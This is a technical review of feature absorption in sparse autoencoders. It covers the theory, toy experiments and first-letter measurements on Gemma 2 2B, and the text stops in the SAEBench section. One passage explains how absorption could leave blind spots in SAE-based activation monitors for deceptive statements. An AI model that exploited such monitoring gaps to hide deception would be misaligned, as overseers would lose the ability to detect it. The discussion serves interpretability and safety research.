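# Whether matching pursuit or transcoders reduce feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

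## Sparse encoders, parent and child concepts, and what absorption is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. Each part is called a latent, and ideally it switches on for only one concept. In feature absorption, a latent that seems to stand for a general concept, such as "starts with S", stays off on some words that start with S, and a latent for something narrower carries that information instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. Matching pursuit and transcoders each change the standard SAE design in a way that might affect absorption. Matching pursuit changes how the autoencoder chooses its latents, using a greedy search,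 while a transcoder changes what the network learns to predict. Understanding either change requires knowing the standard design, which starts from a guess about how language models store concepts.

### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, which later layers use in their computations. Interpreting an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time rarely works. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

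Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked from a different picture. A feature, meaning a concept that the model itself represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a weighted sum of the directions of whichever features are present:

$$a = x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength on this input. The familiar evidence comes from arithmetic on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen".

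A model can have more features than dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, any feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly present too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

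The picture is an assumption and may not hold everywhere. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues cite evidence that models arrange days, months and years on circles, which take two dimensions each, but they add that this interpretation is contested. Absorption does not require such exceptions, since Chanin and colleagues produced it in artificial data that fit the picture exactly.

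### Encoder, decoder and four ways to enforce sparsity

Methods such as principal component analysis return at most one component per dimension, so they cannot give each feature its own component when a model has more features than dimensions. An SAE learns a larger set of directions, called its dictionary, without needing labels. It allows only a few of these directions to contribute to any one activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on activations recorded at a chosen point in a language model. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an SAE learned more than 4,000 directions from a layer of 512 neurons.

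The network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into latent values $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent. Its dot product with the activation, adjusted by the biases, gives that latent's score, and the function $\sigma$ decides which scores survive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. These columns are the dictionary. Training minimises

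$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, $S(f)$ is a penalty on using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Some designs add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing. The average number of latents active per input goes by the name L0.

The original design sets negative scores to zero (the ReLU function) and penalises the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty). It uses the sum in place of a count of active latents because a count provides no useful gradient for training. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, which makes the reconstruction worse. Halving every latent value and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction,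 so designers usually fix each decoder column at length one.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose an alternative, JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. The penalty counts active latents directly, and training uses an estimated gradient for scores near the threshold.

TopK drops the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input and zeroes the rest, which sets L0 directly. The drawback is that every input gets the same number of latents, however much it contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs. Some inputs then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces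 the batch rule, which turns the encoder into a JumpReLU.

Suppose four latents score 2.0, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5 on some input. ReLU keeps the first three, with an L1 penalty of 2.7. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps the first two at their full values. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the first. BatchTopK might keep one or three, depending on how high the scores are for other inputs in the batch.

All four are threshold-based encoders, which compute every score in a single pass with one linear map and then apply a cut-off to decide which latents are active. Latents may compete for places, as they do under TopK, but no latent's score depends on what another has already accounted for. This simplicity is partly deliberate. Shi and colleagues trace it to an argument that a more elaborate, iterative search might find structure that the language model itself cannot use. The researchers who proposed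 this argument did not test it.

The most important detail for absorption is that a latent's encoder row and decoder column are separate vectors, so the conditions under which the latent fires can stop matching the direction it adds.

### Parent, child and the silent exception

Many concepts form hierarchies. For example, a golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Two features are parent and child if the child is never active without the parent, though the parent may be active alone. "Starts with S" is a parent of "short" because "short" starts with S, as do many other words.

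Ideally, an SAE would have one latent for "short" and one for "starts with S", and both would fire on the word "short". But the SAE can reconstruct that word equally well with only one active latent. The decoder column of the "short" latent can point along the sum of the "short" and "starts with S" directions. The encoder row of the "starts with S" latent can include a negative amount of the "short" direction, so that its score drops below the cut-off whenever the word appears.

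In feature absorption, a parent's latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a child's latent carries the parent's direction there. In the example, the "starts with S" latent keeps the right decoder direction and still fires on "sun" or "silver", but it no longer fires on "short". The L1 penalty is not the only incentive for absorption. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern under BatchTopK, where using one fewer latent on "short" frees a slot for another latent.

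In partial absorption, the parent's latent still fires alongside the child's, but much more weakly than it should. Chanin and colleagues produced this in artificial data by letting the parent's strength vary between inputs. A single column mixes parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it cannot match both strengths when the parent's varies, and the parent's latent fires weakly to make up the difference.

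*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, for cases where a parent concept and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction. The narrow concepts then lose their own latents. In Chanin and colleagues' sense, the narrow latent survives and the general one fails to fire in some cases where it should, so a result about one kind of absorption may not hold for the other.

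### Splitting and hedging

Wider dictionaries often replace one general latent with several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting, and it can be mistaken for absorption. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. In both cases, the narrower latents together still cover the original concept. Under absorption, the general latent remains and seems intact, but it fails to fire on some examples of the concept, and the latent that fires instead looks like a latent for a single word.

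Splitting is less harmful, but it does not necessarily reveal anything about the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on data with exactly two clusters, in which a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

Feature hedging is a different fault that appears when the dictionary is too small to hold correlated features separately. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and a child feature, with the child present in a fifth of the cases where the parent was. The latent learned the parent with the child mixed in at about a quarter of the parent's weight, in both the encoder and decoder, because reconstructing two features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. A stronger L1 penalty did not help.

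In absorption, unlike in hedging, the dictionary has latents for both features, sparsity causes the problem, and the encoder and decoder learn different directions. Absorption also requires a hierarchy between the features, whereas hedging requires only correlation. Narrowing the dictionary reduces absorption but worsens hedging, and widening it does the reverse. Widening does not eliminate hedging, though, since Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso still measured some at 65,536 latents on the language model Gemma 2 2B. A mixed latent may not always be an error. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge correlated features, in which case the mixture describes it correctly.

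### Detectors, circuits and probes

The gap matters largely because it is hard to see. People tend to name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and under absorption those inputs fit the name. The inputs that contradict the name are among those where the latent is off.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) examines this use on GPT-4o. Its autoencoder keeps 64 latents per token during training and applies a threshold afterwards, so that a monitor can compute one latent without the others. If a latent for deceptive statements failed to activate on one kind of deception, the monitor would consistently miss that kind, and tests on other kinds would not reveal the gap.

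Absorption also complicates circuit tracing. A circuit is the chain of components through which a model arrives at an answer. An analyst who follows the "starts with S" latent through a spelling task finds that it plays no part for "short". The analyst must add the "short" latent to the circuit, and another latent for every other exception, so the circuit ends up with many more latents than one would expect for a single concept.

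To find a gap, researchers need an independent way to tell that the feature is present. They use a linear probe, a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) fitted to labeled activations. For first letters, the spelling provides the labels. If the probe detects S on a token while the S latent is off, that token is a candidate for absorption, though there may be other explanations. A probe shows only that a property is readable from the activations, not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that many properties are readable in this way even in networks with random weights.

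A k-sparse probe uses at most $k$ latents. Chanin and colleagues first fit a probe to all the latents with an L1 penalty, keep the $k$ with the largest weights, and then fit an ordinary probe to those. These probes help distinguish splitting from absorption. In one autoencoder they examined, adding a second latent sharply improved the probe for the letter L, because the concept had split by case, but barely improved the probe for N. Only the words that all the split latents miss are then worth checking for absorption.

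### Two separate changes

A matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) encodes an activation by greedily picking one latent, subtracting its contribution and picking the next based on what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, liken it to a TopK encoder that selects latents in series instead of in parallel. An MP-SAE scores each latent using its decoder direction, so it has no separate encoder matrix in which to store an exception such as "unless the word is 'short'", as a threshold-based encoder does. However, there is still a reward for using few latents, and a decoder column that combines parent and child can represent both with one pick instead of two.

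A transcoder learns to predict a component's output from that component's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's encoder normally has the same form as an SAE's; Shi and colleagues define it as a linear map followed by ReLU. Each latent still has a separate encoder row, and training still favours fewer active latents. If a transcoder does absorb less, the cause would therefore have to be its different prediction target.

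The two changes are therefore independent. A transcoder could use a pursuit encoder, and a good result for matching pursuit on the ordinary target would not be evidence about transcoders with a threshold encoder.

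## One parent and one child: why sparsity rewards merging them

One parent feature and one child feature are enough to show what an SAE gains from absorption. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues describe a family of autoencoders that ranges from no absorption to full absorption, and they calculate the training loss for each. All of them reconstruct the input perfectly, but the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases.

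### The proof

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors giving the directions of the parent and the child. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and the child never appears without the parent. The activation is therefore $d_1$ when the parent appears alone, with probability $p_{10}$; $d_1 + d_2$ when both appear, with probability $p_{11}$; and zero when neither does. The SAE uses ReLU and has no biases.

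A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $d_1 - \delta d_2$ | $d_1$ |
| Child's latent | $d_2$ | $d_2 + \delta d_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent reads and writes exactly one feature. At $\delta = 1$, the parent's encoder row contains a full negative copy of the child, and the child's decoder column contains a full copy of the parent.

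When the parent appears alone, its latent scores $(d_1 - \delta d_2)\cdot d_1 = 1$ and the child's latent scores 0, so the output is $d_1$, as it should be. When both appear, the parent's latent scores $(d_1 - \delta d_2)\cdot(d_1 + d_2) = 1 - \delta$ and the child's latent scores 1. The output is then

$$(1-\delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2$$

which is correct for every value of $\delta$. The parent's latent contributes $\delta$ less of the parent direction, and the child's column makes up exactly that amount. When neither feature is present, both latents stay at zero.

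The L1 penalty adds up the latent values. They sum to 1 when the parent is alone and to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present, so the expected cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Its slope with respect to $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$, so more absorption lowers the sparsity penalty as long as the child ever occurs. The reconstruction error stays at zero along the whole path, so any positive penalty weight $\lambda$ favours full absorption.

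In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The sparsity penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The average number of active latents for the pair falls by the same amount, because each input containing the child now activates one latent instead of two.

The proof lets the child's decoder column grow from length 1 to length $\sqrt{2}$ as $\delta$ rises, but most SAEs fix the length of each column at one. The child's latent then has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to produce the same output, and the penalty on a child input is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2} + 1 - \delta$. This still falls with every increase in $\delta$, but only from 2 to about 1.41. With the numbers above, the expected penalty goes from 0.30 to 0.27. Fixing the lengths therefore removes about two-fifths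 of the reduction, but merging still lowers the penalty.

### Counting latents instead of adding them up

An L0 penalty behaves differently along this path because it counts a weakly active latent the same as a strongly active one. For any $\delta$ below 1, the parent's latent still fires on child inputs, so the average L0 stays at 0.30. It drops to 0.25 only when $\delta$ reaches 1. Training can therefore follow the gradual decrease in L1 toward $\delta = 1$, but a pure L0 penalty provides no gradient along the way.

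A JumpReLU threshold makes the parent's latent turn off on child inputs at a smaller $\delta$. With a threshold of 0.5, it turns off once $\delta$ passes 0.5. The output is then missing $1-\delta$ of the parent direction, which gives a squared error of $(1-\delta)^2$. Training can remove that error by raising $\delta$ to 1.

TopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but merging the parent and child frees one of the $k$ slots. That slot can go to a feature that would otherwise have been excluded, which improves reconstruction. The size of the improvement depends on how tight the limit of $k$ is.

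### Four features in fifty dimensions

The proof shows that absorbed weights give a lower loss than clean ones, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues generated synthetic activations from four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents, one for each feature, on 100 million of these activations.

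When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with each latent's encoder row and decoder column matching one true feature. The researchers then made only one change, allowing one of the rarer features to appear only when the common one was present, while keeping it on 5% of inputs overall. The SAE recovered the two unrelated features as well as before, but the parent's encoder row now had a hole for the child, as in the proof.

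*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier post on these experiments, reports that the parent's latent fired at 0.99 when only the parent was present. When both features were present, the parent's latent was at 0 and the child's was at 1.42, almost exactly the $\sqrt{2}$ that full absorption requires when columns have length one.

Absorption needs the encoder and decoder to differ, so the post also includes a test of an SAE that uses the same weights for both. In the notation of the proof, this forces $d_1 - \delta d_2$ to equal $d_1$, which is only possible at $\delta = 0$. Absorption disappeared in the four-feature setting and in a harder one with ten features in nine dimensions, although reconstruction in the harder setting was no longer perfect. However, *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, reports that shared weights fail to prevent absorption in toy data when the SAE has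 fewer latents than there are features, and that SAEs of this type trained on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to show absorption or something similar. Matching pursuit also lacks a separate encoder, but it picks latents one at a time, so these results do not show how it behaves on the same parent-child pair.

### Partial absorption

When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 in the nested experiment, the SAE settled on a compromise:

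| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Setting $\delta = 0.78$ accounts for nearly all of these numbers. When the child is present and the parent has strength $x$, the parent's latent scores $x - \delta$. This gives 0.22 and 0.12 in the second and third rows and a negative score in the last, which ReLU turns into 0. The child's latent should fire at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$.

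Absorption probably stops near 0.78 because latent values cannot be negative. A fully absorbed column adds one unit of the parent direction to every child input. That is too much whenever the parent is weaker than usual, and no latent can subtract the excess. A column with less of the parent usually adds too little, which the parent's latent can correct. The earlier post gives the standard deviation of the parent's strength as 0.1, though the paper calls this figure a variance. If it is a standard deviation, 0.78 is about two standard deviations below the average, so the column rarely adds too much.

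The parent's latent becomes a poor detector of the parent, because its value no longer tracks how strongly the parent is present across inputs. When the parent has strength 1, the latent fires at full strength if the child is absent and at about a fifth of that if the child is present. When the child is present and the parent is somewhat weaker, the latent does not fire at all.

There is some evidence of the same thing outside artificial data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found both the familiar "hard" absorption and a continuous "soft" form in SAEs trained on visual data. They conclude that the two together systematically reduce the quality of hierarchies built from the latents.

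### When the child sometimes appears alone

The proof assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. Many pairs of concepts are only nearly nested, so Chanin and colleagues also let the child appear alone in 5% of its cases. Absorption then increases reconstruction error, because a column that contains the parent adds the parent to inputs that lack it.

The SAE absorbed less under these conditions, but it did not stop. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was there too. How far this goes depends on the weight of the sparsity penalty, which the earlier post varied in its own version of the experiment:

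| Features present | Parent's latent, L1 weight 0.005 | Child's latent, L1 weight 0.005 | Parent's latent, L1 weight 0.02 | Child's latent, L1 weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Both | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

At the lower weight, each latent at least fires on all the inputs where it should. At the higher weight, the parent's latent does not fire when the child is present, just as if the nesting were perfect. The child's column now points about halfway between the two features, which distorts the inputs where the child appears alone. The child's latent fires at 0.70 on them, and the output contains about half a unit of the child and half a unit of the parent, which is absent from those inputs. A strong correlation is therefore enough for absorption if the penalty is high, even without a strict logical hierarchy.

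### Twelve features under BatchTopK

Both effects so far occurred with an L1 penalty. To test a design without one, Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$. They used a larger set of twelve features at right angles to one another, because a small SAE with a relatively large $k$ does not learn correct features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the ten other features on 15% of inputs, independently. The SAE again learned a clear absorption pattern for the parent and child.

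An average input contains $10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features, but the batch rule allows only two latents per input, so a clean dictionary has to leave out some features on some inputs. Absorption saves one latent on each of the 24% of inputs that contain the child. This brings the average down to 1.90, which is within the limit, so an absorbed dictionary can usually represent every feature.

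The same arithmetic suggests that absorption would bring no such benefit if the limit were well above 2.14. But choosing a high enough limit is hard in practice, because nobody knows how many features a language model's activation contains, and a limit that is too high causes other errors.

### From two features to many

The proof assumes that the features are at right angles and have constant strength, and that the SAE already represents every other feature correctly. It also compares only one family of weights. The experiments relax some of these conditions. Absorption still occurred with ten features in nine dimensions, where every pair of directions overlapped slightly, and a weaker form occurred when the parent's strength varied.

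The choice of weights matters because a better solution might exist outside the family. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a proof, from a research agenda by Lionel Levine, that covers every possible dictionary for two features. It shows that the best dictionary has one column for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child, which is the decoder of full absorption. But the proof assumes that each activation receives the best possible sparse code for the dictionary, whereas an SAE has to approximate that code with a single pass through its encoder.

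Plascencia then found that trained autoencoders did not reach this solution when there were many features. The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to about eight present at once. The share of features in nested pairs ranged from none to all. Across 200 training runs that followed a protocol fixed in advance and 3,300 faster runs with a more common training procedure, no autoencoder recovered all the features and no latent met the definition of a merged pair. Doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing.

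This result does not show that the SAEs separated parents from children. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but in the main runs their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In a typical run, the cosine similarity between the median feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, well below the 0.95 that Plascencia required for a match. The argument for absorption assumes that an SAE has found something close to the true features, so that it has a parent and a child to merge, and these SAEs had not. Plascencia suggests several possible reasons why the results differ from those of smaller experiments, including the number of features present at once and the use of a basic L1 design without any method for reviving dead latents. The proof shows that there is an incentive to merge parent and child, but training may not reach that solution.

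*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) instead attributes absorption to training getting stuck. It takes the example of a parent concept, "dog", made up of four breeds. The paper proves that if an encoder exists with a latent that fires on all four breeds, another exists with one latent that fires on three of them and a separate latent that fires on the fourth. It connects such patterns to what it calls partial minima, where adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss, even though a better solution exists.

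This account covers transcoders as well as SAEs, because the mathematics allows the training target to differ from the input. But it shows only that training could stop at an absorbed pattern, not how often it does. It also uses an approximation in which only one feature is present at a time, so it leaves out the saving that Chanin and colleagues calculate, which arises when parent and child are present together. That saving better explains the toy experiments, where independent features were recovered perfectly and absorption rose with the sparsity penalty.

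### Children that collapse into their parent

HiPACE, the method in which Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for children that merge into a shared direction, also begins with a small calculation. Its setting is a family of concepts such as fruit, with several members that can be present at the same time. The family has a shared direction $v$, and each child adds its own direction $r_i$, scaled by a number $\alpha$, so that child $i$ contributes $v + \alpha r_i$. All of the directions have length one and are at right angles. An activation with $k$ children present is therefore

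$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i$$

where the sum runs over the children that are present. The cost is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent. Three ways of encoding this activation are worth comparing:

| Code | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$ | $k + 1$ | 0 | $\lambda(k+1)$ |
| One latent for each child, $v + \alpha r_i$ | $k$ | 0 | $\lambda k$ |
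| One latent for $v$ only | 1 | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ |

Zhang and colleagues' main theorem compares the codes in the last two rows. Using only the shared direction loses what distinguishes the children, at a cost of $\alpha^2$ for each one, but it saves $k - 1$ latents. It is at least as cheap when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

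The boundary is $2\alpha^2$ with two children present and about $1.33\alpha^2$ with four. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.25, for example, two children collapse into their parent once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, and four do so once it reaches 0.33. The more children are present, the smaller the $\lambda$ at which they merge, although the boundary never falls below $\alpha^2$. The theorem does not cover dictionaries that keep the shared direction and only some of the children's own directions, but Zhang and colleagues show separately that such a mixture never beats both pure codes.

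The boundary does not exist for $k = 1$ because the formula would divide by zero. With only one child present, the shared direction saves no latents compared with the child's own latent and reconstructs the input less accurately, so it is never the best option. Yet Chanin and colleagues analyse this case. The word "short" contains one child, and the saving comes from moving from the top row of the table (two latents) to the middle row (one latent).

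The code that Zhang and colleagues treat as preserving the children is therefore absorbed in Chanin and colleagues' sense, because each child's latent includes the parent direction. Staying below the HiPACE boundary protects the narrow latents but doesn't keep the general latent firing on their inputs. In the idealised case, silencing the parent latent lowers the loss at any positive sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction, whereas collapsing the family lowers the loss only above the boundary and always loses information. In practice, a silent parent makes it harder to detect fruit, while a collapsed family makes it harder to tell apples from pears.

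Zhang and colleagues checked the boundary on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. In all 30, the point at which the shared direction began to give a lower loss on half of the relevant inputs was within 15% of the prediction. This mainly checks the algebra, since it compares the same two losses from which they derived the formula. A better test used trained TopK SAEs. In 12 of 16 combinations, the transition came within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual children.

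The results on a real language model are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small model with publicly available SAEs, and families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. Before looking at the data, they predicted that members of families with a higher estimated boundary would share the same most active latent less, and they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was instead positive, at +0.41, and they traced much of this to the effect of family size on the score.

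They then developed a different measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's columns match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the individual children. Controlling for family size, this measure correlated with the estimated boundary at −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. Without changing the method, they applied it to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. They did not find the same correlations in families assembled from unrelated nouns.

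The result was replicated on new families, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only loosely connected to the theorem. The estimate uses the total number of children in a family instead of the number present at once, and the two layers need different ways of computing the shared direction. Adding the family's direction to the model's activations made the parent category more likely as an output, but adding a child's direction had exactly the same median effect, so the experiment cannot distinguish a parent's latent from its children's.

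None of these measurements tests for a general latent that fails to fire. Zhang and colleagues say their theorem does not predict the gaps Chanin and colleagues found. They attribute those gaps to the dynamics of the L1 penalty, but the BatchTopK experiment produced the same pattern without an L1 penalty.

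## The first-letter test on Gemma 2 2B and how absorption is measured

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers can't compare latents with them directly, as they can in artificial data. Testing for absorption therefore requires a concept that is easy to label and that the model can clearly identify. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. Each letter is the parent concept of many words, and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, is good at naming first letters.

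The first-letter test used JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a wide range of L0 values. They come from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2's residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model reads from and adds to.

For each letter, the researchers took the latent that best matched a linear probe and compared the two as classifiers using F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires). No autoencoder matched the probe. At low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true. Absorption would produce missed words, but so would too high a threshold, so they looked at what happens on a single missed word.

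### The latent that misses "short"

In a layer 3 autoencoder with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fires on one S word after another. But it does not fire on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead.

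The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But on "short" it fires at about five times the magnitude of latent 6510, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the general latent normally would. In the two-feature proof, a fully absorbed column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its parent. The figure is much lower here, probably because the column also encodes everything else the model represents about the word.

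To find out whether the model uses this S component, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation, which means setting one latent to zero and measuring how the model's answer changes. They inserted the autoencoder into the model and added its reconstruction error back in, so that the insertion alone changed nothing. They then asked for the first letter of "short" and measured

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

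where $g$ is the model's raw score (logit) for each capital letter and $y$ is the correct one. Ablating latent 1085 changed $m$ by more than 6. No other latent had an effect of even 0.5.

The effect could still have come from something else in the latent, such as the meaning of the word. To check, the researchers projected the S probe direction out of latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. The ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the latent had influenced the answer through its S component.

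Another experiment tested whether the general latents also affect spelling. The researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for a random other letter to its usual value. In the best autoencoders at layers 7 to 9, this often made the model name the new letter. But the averages combine words where the change worked completely with words where it had no effect. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, since switching off a general latent does nothing on a word where it is already inactive.

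### From one word to an absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a procedure that they could run on hundreds of autoencoders:

1. Prompt the model with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then with the same phrase for a new word. Record the activation at the new word.
2. Fit a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words. Use the remaining 20% for evaluation.
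3. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probes. Start with the best single latent and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, which indicates feature splitting.
4. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 of them, draw a random 200.
5. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on these words with integrated gradients, which approximates the effect by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
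6. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The result is a ratio:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S words and the main latents miss 80 of them. If 30 of the 80 have a dominant substitute, the absorption rate is 3%. The procedure cannot attribute the other 50 misses to a single latent.

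The researchers chose the three thresholds by inspecting examples. They judged that an F1 step from 0.01 to 0.05, a cosine cut-off from just above 0 to 0.05 or a margin from 0.5 to 3.0 would work about as well. The "short" case easily meets the cosine and margin conditions. The researchers also tried comparing the correct letter with the strongest incorrect letter instead of the average of the others, which gave a curve of nearly the same shape and slightly higher rates.

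Across the Gemma Scope autoencoders, absorption increased as L0 fell and as the dictionary grew wider, but showed no clear trend across layers. The two-feature argument predicts the effect of L0. A wider dictionary has more room for latents dedicated to single words, and these latents do the absorbing.

In an independent replication, the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák measured first-letter absorption in layer 12 autoencoders with 16,000 latents. The absorption rate averaged 3.2% and ranged from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Raising L0 has a drawback, however, because the letter latents in less sparse autoencoders fire on many words that start with other letters.

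Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used an L1 penalty on both models and also TopK on Llama. They found absorption in every case, so the problem is not limited to JumpReLU or Gemma. There were too few runs to rank the designs, and L0 varied from about 25 to 110, which would by itself affect the absorption rate.

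### Where the ablation test stops working

The procedure works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. The model first gathers information about the word at the word's own position. Attention, which moves information between positions, then copies the first letter to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The researchers swapped activations between prompts and found that this transfer happens at around layer 18. After that, changing the activation at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, so an ablation cannot detect absorption there even if latents still absorb the letter.

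The rate also undercounts absorption in earlier layers. It misses words on which two or more latents share the absorption, because no single latent's effect stands out. It also misses partial absorption, because even one weakly firing main latent excludes a word. Chanin and colleagues accepted both omissions because they wanted to establish that absorption exists, for which a false positive would have been worse than a false negative. But in a comparison of two autoencoders, a design that turned complete absorption into partial absorption would appear to have eliminated absorption.

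### SAEBench: projections in place of ablations

The most widely used measure comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. They inspected autoencoders by hand and found that weakly firing main latents and shared absorption were common, and that in some autoencoders most cases involved one or both. Their measure therefore calculates how much of the letter's direction each latent supplies, instead of the effect of removing that latent.

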